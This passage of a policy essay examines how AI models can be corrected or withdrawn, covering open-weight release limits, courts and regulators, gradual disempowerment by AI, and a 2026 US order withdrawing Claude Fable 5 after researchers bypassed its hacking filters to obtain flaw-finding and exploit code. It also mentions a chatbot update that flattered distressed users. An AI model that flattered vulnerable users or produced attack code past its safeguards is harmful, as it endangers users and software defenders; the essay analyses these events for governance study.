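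The second condition seems right, since a ban that only changes the country of publication protects nobody. The demand for clear evidence is harder to accept because release is irreversible. In the example above, a 20% chance of serious harm falls well short of clear evidence that the model is dangerous, yet it is enough to make waiting the better choice. For some harms, the clearest evidence will come from people using the model, when it is too late to block the release.

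The threshold is also very high. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did terrible harm to particular children, but probably not what Buytaert calls catastrophic harm. Buytaert's other rules would have to cover it, and they would need legal force because Civitai declined to act when asked.

Short of a ban, a government could require a developer to host a model for a few weeks and let outsiders test it before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did voluntarily. This would burden a small developer, but far less than a ban would. Anthropic's Amodei has supported mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, both open and closed, and has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

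### The open-closed gap and withdrawal orders

Open-weight models also limit what anyone can achieve by withdrawing a closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have had equally good models in private even earlier.

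The gap in cybersecurity is wider. In October, Epoch AI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its index of hacking skills, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). AISI tested two slightly older open models and estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap widened again between July and October.

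If a government orders a closed model withdrawn because of what it can do, the order keeps that ability out of general circulation only until an open model matches it. The time gained is roughly the lag between the closed model's release and the matching open model's, minus the time the closed model was already public. If the lag is six months, withdrawing the closed model two months after its release gains about four months.

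Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic disabled under a US government directive in June 2026, gives a rough idea of how much time withdrawing a model gains. Even if it had never returned, anyone with enough hardware could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscores it on Raschka's index, by 4 November, less than five months after Fable 5's release. By 1 December they could also have downloaded Ergo, a model from an American company at about Fable 5's level. But models with similar overall scores may differ greatly in the particular ability that worried the government. Kimi K3 was far behind the top American models in hacking, and Moonshot deliberately held back its successor. The directive might therefore delay access to a dangerous skill for longer than the overall scores suggest.

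Restricting access to a model can help even if open models match it several months later, because people can use the delay. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argued in June that progress in open models had undercut the case for restricting Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced that model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open model, had similar strengths. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open models, but Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models.

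The value of a delay depends on how quickly people install repairs, because defenders who find a flaw during the delay gain little until the repair reaches people's computers. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

The gap matters much less when the problem is a fault in a particular product. An order to stop a chatbot from flattering people in distress protects that chatbot's users no matter how good the open alternatives are. But some users may want the flattery, as the campaign for GPT-4o showed. If they move to an open model on their own computers, no company can send their most dangerous conversations to a safer model or change the model they are using to comply with a later order.

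## How courts, elections and regulators correct institutions

Institutions resist correction too, but in a democracy outsiders have formal ways to overrule the people who run them. Outsiders can sue, vote out the government or complain to a regulator. The rules vary by country, so the table describes three specific cases, which are a civil lawsuit in the United States, a British general election, and a competition case at the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union.

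| | Lawsuit | Election | Competition case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Someone the practice has harmed or soon will | The prime minister, at least every five years | The Commission, on its own initiative or after a complaint |
| Evidence needed | Usually enough to show that the claim is more likely true than not | None | Enough to convince the EU's courts if the company appeals |
| Who decides | A judge or jury | Voters | The commissioners |
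| What they can do | Award damages, or order someone to do or stop something | Replace the government, which can then ask Parliament to repeal a law | Fine the company and order it to end the practice |
| Appeal | To a higher court | At the next election | To two levels of EU courts |

### Three corrections and how long they took

In 1990, prisoners in California sued the state over mental health care in its prisons, and in 2001 others sued over medical care. The state settled the 2001 suit by promising improvements that it then failed to make. In 2005 a federal judge found that a prisoner was dying needlessly every six or seven days. California's prisons held almost twice as many people as they were built for, and in August 2009 a panel of three judges, hearing both cases together, ordered the state to cut the prison population to 137.5% of capacity within two years. Congress had required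 prisoners seeking such an order to prove by clear and convincing evidence that crowding was the main cause of the poor care. The US Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four in May 2011, in *Brown v. Plata*. After several extensions, California met the limit in early 2015, nearly 14 years after the medical care suit began. People in its state prisons can't vote, so they could not have sought these changes through an election.

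Britain abolished its identity cards after an election changed the government. A law of March 2006 had created the cards and a national register to hold people's fingerprints and other details. The two main opposition parties promised to scrap both, and formed a coalition government after the election of May 2010. Their bill became law that December, the cards stopped being valid a month later, and the government destroyed the register in February 2011, nine months after the election but almost five years after the original law. Voters could not decide on identity cards alone, because the same ballot also decided who would run the economy after a financial crisis. The new government also kept a similar card for foreign residents, many of whom could not vote.

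In November 2009 Foundem, a British price-comparison site, complained to the European Commission, the EU's competition regulator, that Google was pushing rivals down its search results while giving its own shopping service a prominent place. The Commission opened an investigation a year later, negotiated without success, and examined data on about 1.7 billion searches. Foundem closed in 2016. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to treat rivals equally, but left it to decide how. Google met the deadline by letting rivals bid for places in its shopping box, which many of them considered inadequate. It lost its last appeal in September 2024.

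OpenAI reversed its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, far faster than any of these three public corrections. But all three public corrections happened even though the people in charge had opposed them.

### What a developer's decision lacks

A court has to rule on a valid claim, and the Commission must give reasons if it rejects a formal complaint. OpenAI had no such duty to answer the 20,000 people who signed petitions to keep GPT-4o, or anyone who wanted it retired sooner.

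Judges and regulators also publish the reasons for their decisions, so the losing side can look for mistakes. Voters don't give reasons, so politicians have to guess what an election result meant. OpenAI published a detailed explanation of the sycophancy episode, but it could choose what to leave out, including the test result for how often users came back. Someone who thinks the explanation is wrong can appeal only if a law gives a court or regulator authority over the matter.

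The public can also remove many officials. Voters can dismiss a government, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission by a two-thirds vote. American federal judges are much harder to remove, though legislators can change most of the laws that judges apply. The people a model affects have no comparable power over the executives of the company that runs it.

The philosopher Karl Popper valued democracy for this power of removal. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) argued that political theorists should ask how a state can let people get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than who should rule, as they had since Plato. He proposed a constitution under which a majority vote can dismiss the government. He supported majority voting because nobody had found a better procedure, not because he thought majorities were usually right. Przeworski, in *Minimalist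 Conception of Democracy*, argues that the mere possibility of changing governments can prevent violence.

Arguments about whether Altman or Amodei can be trusted with powerful AI are a version of the question Popper rejected, which was who should rule. He would ask instead how the people affected could replace them. Popper objected even to a benevolent dictator, who would take responsibility away from everyone else. A company isn't a dictatorship, and its customers can leave or complain, but his objection still has some force when a company makes good decisions about a model without giving the people affected any part in them.

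Popper also thought voters need to know whom to blame. He opposed proportional representation partly because it tends to produce coalitions, whose members can blame one another. Outsiders face a similar problem when Amodei writes that "we" decided to delay training, or when OpenAI holds back a model without saying who made the decision.

He acknowledged in passing that civil servants are difficult or impossible to hold to account, which is a gap in his theory. Regulators are civil servants, and elections affect them only indirectly.

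### Capture and unequal influence

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually get the regulation they want, and that it mainly benefits them. Economists call this *regulatory capture*. Suppose a proposed rule would save ten million customers $4 a year each and cost one company $40 million a year. The company will pay lawyers and lobbyists to fight it. Few customers will spend an evening campaigning for the rule to save $4, especially since they would save the money even if only other people campaigned.

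One of Stigler's examples of capture was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since it was created in 1938. Capture can end, as it did when Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978 and later closed the board. AI regulators would face the same pressure, because a few developers have a great deal at stake and know far more about their models than anyone else.

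Elections may not counteract this, because ordinary voters have little influence either, according to a well-known argument. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) used national surveys that asked Americans whether they favoured 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with median and 90th-percentile incomes, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

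Average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups all seemed to influence policy when considered separately. When Gilens and Page put all three in one regression, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for affluent citizens and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. Other things being equal, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens supported it. When support among affluent citizens rose from 20% to 80%, the chance rose from 18% to 45%.

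"Testing Theories of American Politics" (Gilens and Page, 2014) found that when 80% of the American public wanted a policy change, it happened only 43% of the time. Defending an existing policy is much easier than changing it, which puts people who want a correction at a disadvantage.

The study has several limits. Average and affluent citizens usually wanted the same things, so average citizens often got their way even if they had no influence. The regression explained only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. The "affluent" had household incomes of about $146,000, far below those of a large company's owners.

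Critics have also questioned the main result. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, found that average citizens got the outcome they preferred on 47% of the 185 proposals where the two income groups were on opposite sides. That may be partly because average citizens were more likely to oppose change. Bashir's simulation suggested that the regression could easily miss their influence, but this evidence is less convincing because the simulation kept only about one in twenty of the datasets it generated. The conference paper *When do the rich win* also found only a slight advantage for the rich over the middle. Most of the inequality it detected came from the power of both groups to block policies.

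The political scientist Peter Enns found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even when middle-income and affluent people differed, outcomes were roughly what they would have been if politicians had listened only to the middle-income group. But Gilens distinguishes agreeing with a policy from influencing it in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*. By the same reasoning, a passenger who happens to prefer vouchers may be happy with the airline's chatbot without having any control over it.

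Enns (2026) makes a more serious criticism in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens's earlier work looked only at policies on which support differed by more than ten percentage points between income groups. This restriction can hide a group's influence through *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. The table uses invented figures, with the same number of policies of each type at 50% support.

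| Support among poorer people | Chance of adoption if richer people like the policy more | Chance of adoption if poorer people like it more | Chance for all policies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | no such policies | 34% |
| 50% | 40% | 28% | 34% |
| 70% | no such policies | 34% | 34% |

For both types of policy, more support among poorer people raises the chance of adoption. This doesn't show in the last column because the policies that poorer people like more are harder to pass for other reasons, such as opposition from organised interests.

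Enns found this pattern in the real data. He also found that the results of the regression with all three groups depend on an uncertain correction for survey errors. The opinions of rich and poor are too similar for these data to separate their influence, so he doesn't conclude that it is equal. But when he treated the public as a single group, policy followed its opinions about as closely as it followed the positions of business groups.

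In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much. Enns replied that the difference between some influence and none matters, because if policymakers ignored most voters, the public could do nothing, which seems right. Both agree that the surveys provide no information about the truly rich. The evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary Americans are powerless, but it can't show how much more influence a large AI developer or its main investors have.

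### Challenging decisions between elections

Voting and public consultation have weaknesses even when nobody is buying influence. A majority may ignore a harm that falls on a small group, and whoever organises a consultation decides whom to invite, which questions are open and what to do with the answers. An AI company makes these decisions when it consults the public, as Anthropic did when it recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude.

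Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people also need ways to challenge particular decisions, which they call *public contestability*. This requires that people can organise, that power is divided among several bodies that can check one another, and that information comes from sources other than the company. Most existing rights to appeal an automated decision belong to individuals, so they are little use against a fault like the one in Optum's algorithm, which no patient could have seen in her own score.

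Australia's robodebt scheme shows how people can contest a government's own software. From 2016, the government used an automated system to look for welfare overpayments. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no income. The government could then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

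Cohen and Suzor list the pressures that exposed the scheme, including complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press reports prompted by a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman and Senate committees. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, and six months later it promised to refund A$721 million. A new government, elected in May 2022, set up a Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023. Officials were technically able to stop averaging people's incomes at any time, but it took more than three years of pressure to make them do so.

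The case supports the view that several channels work better together than any one alone. It also shows that contesting decisions takes a lot of time and effort from people who have little of either. Cohen and Suzor accept that dividing power slows decisions. That would be dangerous if a company could keep a harmful model running during an appeal. Google had to comply with the Commission's order while its appeals continued, and the same rule would suit an urgent correction to a model.

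### Gradual disempowerment

A government that can ignore its citizens has little reason to correct anything on their behalf. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could put governments in this position without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. People visibly influence a state by voting, but the state also needs them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that it encouraged states to extend political rights and public education. They point to *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens.

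If AI did most of the work, governments would collect much of their tax from AI profits and would lose less by neglecting people's education or rights. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to attack a crowd, but automated forces might not. AI could also draft laws and help decide cases, and the law might become too complicated for people to use without AI. Elections and courts could continue but have less and less effect on what the state does.

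Giving people a share of the wealth would replace their lost wages but not their influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer need their taxes. Such a government might still have the legal power to order a model corrected, but it would have little reason to use that power against a company that paid for much of its budget.

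"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenues, and making democratic procedures faster and more representative. But it argues that limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let the economy, culture and the state keep one another in check can also spread harm. They cite tobacco companies, which used their money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes.

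The comparison with oil states is also not decisive. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a strong democracy, perhaps because its institutions were well established before then. However, Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway isn't evidence of what would happen in a state that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument treats technology as the driving force and people as bystanders. In the scenario, each change makes the next one worse, and hardly anyone resists. Jedlička expects people to organise, countries to take different paths, and serious conflict to break out, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. Any of these could slow or reverse the process.

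This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies would use their growing wealth to turn policy and public opinion against resistance. Some forms of resistance, such as strikes, would also stop working sooner than others, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Voting can work for as long as officials obey the result.

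## The US government's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The European Commission took more than seven years to order Google to change its shopping results. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models about a day after a complaint about one of them reached senior officials. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) described this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

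Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws.

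Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's filters. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, told the company. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But a person familiar with Amazon's side told Politico's Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

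### The 90-minute deadline and the written order

Bessent and other senior officials met on Friday morning, and Anthropic's Amodei joined three calls with them that day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Both models were still running at about 2:30 pm, when the deadline would have passed.

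The written order arrived at 5:21 pm. Willison had set a script to send Fable a greeting every minute. It got a normal reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 with instructions to switch to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The 90-minute deadline Anthropic was reportedly given came with the telephone call, more than four hours before the order, so the log does not contradict reports of it. The call appears to have been a demand backed by a threat, because Commerce imposed its legal restrictions in the letter. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic needed a little over four and a half hours to cut off access.

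In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. He warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this would happen and wanted the models gone for all users. The telephone call supports that reading because, by Anthropic's account, the caller asked for a complete takedown, not a nationality check.

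Businesses that had built on Fable lost it without notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to search their software for any alias or routing rule that still pointed to either model. Companies whose software automatically adopted the newest Claude were especially exposed.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, but customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it on those companies' platforms.

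The order worked quickly because Anthropic ran or could control every copy in public use. Restoring the models took much longer than removing them, as it had when Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people.

### How dangerous the bypass was

As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its hacking filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It classifies successful bypasses, or *jailbreaks*, by how far they go beyond this margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests inside the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks.

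Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic classed this as minor. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same task. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software ask every day.

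The administration thought the bypass was far more serious. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

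Anthropic has the better argument on the published evidence, but almost all of that evidence comes from Anthropic. It ran the comparison with weaker models and gave Moussouris the report. The government may have had classified evidence that the technique could do more than the published evidence shows.

Officials also had to act before anyone knew what the technique could do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If someone has found a way around such a model's filters, a pause of a few days to test it is reasonable, for much the same reason that a developer might wait before publishing weights. That argument doesn't justify 18 days without Fable unless the tests found something worse. It is also weaker because, by Anthropic's account, US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards for weeks before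 the release, which gave the government a chance to object.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government until its own defences were stronger. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos and then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. If officials were mainly worried about who had Mythos, repairing Fable's filters would not have addressed their concern.

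### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that when the classifier misses the technique, the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The 99% figure covers one technique and doesn't measure how well Fable resists others. If Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model, so the classifier did little for public safety while causing more false alarms for programmers. The published repair also doesn't distinguish foreign users from Americans, although nationality was the legal basis of the order. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy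 Commerce on that point.

Neither side could appeal to an agreed scale of severity, because the industry had none. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what people can already do with other tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the answers into an attack?
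- How easily can someone else find or obtain the technique?

Amazon's finding would score low on the first question if weaker models can do the same work. A shared scale would have let the two sides argue more precisely that Friday. But the companies whose models would be scored are writing the scale, and the government would still have to decide which score justifies a withdrawal.

### "Recklessness" and refusal

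The administration blamed the order on Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said its response to the problem had destroyed trust. In NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, another official said export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Officials also said they couldn't reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this false, and a person close to the company said Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request.

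Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details of the problem. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic did not take the models down when the caller demanded it, since both were running when the letter arrived. But that doesn't show that it refused to repair the filters. Nobody could have repaired them properly in 90 minutes, and the eventual repair took about two weeks.

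Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. But it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

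Anthropic's history with the administration made the motive for the June order harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is fighting in court. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection between this dispute and the order. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The officials could have been sincerely concerned about security and still have treated a company they disliked more harshly than another. Nobody can tell from one case whether they did, and the government didn't publish a standard to compare it with.

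Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* asked several specialists who should make such decisions. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI wanted the government to have the authority, regardless of its current abilities, because companies competing in the field can't also regulate it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, didn't want either companies or the government to have full control. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, called the process "very ad hoc" and pointed out that people are only as safe as the least safe model on the market. Gleave's point weakens the case for an order that applies to only one company, because if the danger was real and GPT-5.5 could do the same work, removing Fable left the public exposed to that danger.

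### The legal basis

Commerce used an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never before used one to cut off access to an AI model.

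The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

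It is doubtful whether using Fable counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and reads a reply, but never receives the weights or source code. In three advisory opinions from between 2009 and 2014, still on its website, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

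Commerce could answer that access to a model lets foreign developers copy its abilities by collecting its replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the existing rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export when the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing a program one.

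The order was also much broader than its second ground, which concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries. The licence requirement applied equally to people with no connection to those services, such as a Canadian accountant.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the authority was at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if, for example, they contained information needed to develop a cyber weapon. But the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers. Export law fits the weights best, but those never left the servers, so a control on them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the filters. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very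 shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems the better one for an order covering every foreign user, though a narrower order might have survived.

### Reasons, a hearing and an appeal

The government did not publish its order, and most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic and the press. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. In it, Lutnick gave no specific details of the danger and did not explain which military use the models made possible, so the government's reasons remained unclear. Accounts still differ on whether the second letter, on 26 June, exempted Fable. Mayer Brown found no exemption for it, while the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that defended the government's concerns, wrote that the letter allowed trusted partners to use both models.

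On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). The members asked what tests the department relied on, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the order lifted. A company would ordinarily need most of this information to comply with such an order or challenge it.

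At a House hearing in July, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler referred questions about the analysis to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Without CAISI's report, outsiders can't tell whether its experts supported the withdrawal. Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not given the order the formal review they would give a licence application, and said the law didn't require one.

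Anthropic argued its case in the calls on Friday and in the talks that followed, but the calls were a poor substitute for a hearing. Anthropic says it didn't know the details of the accusation, and the officials it was trying to persuade were also the ones who would decide.

The first reported legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, so a ruling could no longer speed Fable's return. Courts can suspend an order while they consider it, but a business that needs its software right away can't count on getting a suspension in time. Google's appeals against the Commission took far longer, but Google had a published decision to challenge and could keep its search engine running in the meantime.

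The way the complaint reached the government is also a poor model for public control. Jassy could contact the Treasury secretary within hours, unlike the patients in the Optum case or the airline's passengers. The government acted quickly because a powerful company complained about a danger that already worried security officials.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order meant to set up a cooperative way to check such models. Under the order, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes it, the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom they choose together. The order doesn't define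 a trusted partner or specify when everyone else may have the model. It also relies on no statute and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

Officials applied the idea to OpenAI before they had finished the framework. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June released the model only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The Journal reported that OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

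In August the administration and the leading companies agreed on the framework, but officials decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models it covered, what thresholds it used or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it also stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards.

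The government has reasons to keep part of such a framework secret, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and detailed results might help attackers. Neither reason applies to the list of obligations, the time limits or the way to contest a decision. A columnist at Semafor suggested that the government had little to hide yet because its methods were so undeveloped. If so, publishing them would reveal little and would let outside experts help improve them.

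### De facto licensing

Critics argue that these events add up to a licensing system that Congress never approved. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the case on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* developed it in more detail. (Conner wrote the second of these as well as the October article in Lawfare, so the two are not independent.)

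A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts and penalises it for acting without permission. The June executive order didn't create one, and OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request. Only Anthropic needed a licence, and only for 18 days. But OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic lost two models, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order. A company with a model as capable as Mythos would take a serious risk by treating that route as optional. For the few companies at that level, the critics are right in substance, though two cases in one month can't establish how consistently the government will apply the policy.

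Under an ordinary licensing system, applicants would at least know what they had to prove. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the current system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. Conner writes in an article for the Center for American Progress that officials could abuse it, for example by naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee, and that the public might never know. There is no evidence that anyone has done this.

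Conner also accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos, and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to do so. The dispute is therefore mostly about the conditions for using that power. In June the US government got the models withdrawn faster than any court or regulator had acted in the earlier cases. It did not publish reasons that would let voters judge whether it had protected them from an attack, punished a company it disliked, or both.

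## Existing legal powers to order a model changed, recalled or deleted

The US Commerce Department had to stretch export law to get Claude Fable 5 withdrawn. Other laws give regulators and courts a firmer basis for correcting AI, though legislators wrote most of them to deal with personal data, unfair business practices or dangerous products. Driverless cars are an example of how such powers work when a regulator already oversees the software.

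### Waymo's recalls and California's freeway ban

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in American cities. Under federal law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and repair it for free. The agency can also order a recall, which the manufacturer can fight in court. Anyone may petition NHTSA to look into a defect. The agency has 120 days to grant or refuse the petition, and must publish its reasons if it refuses.

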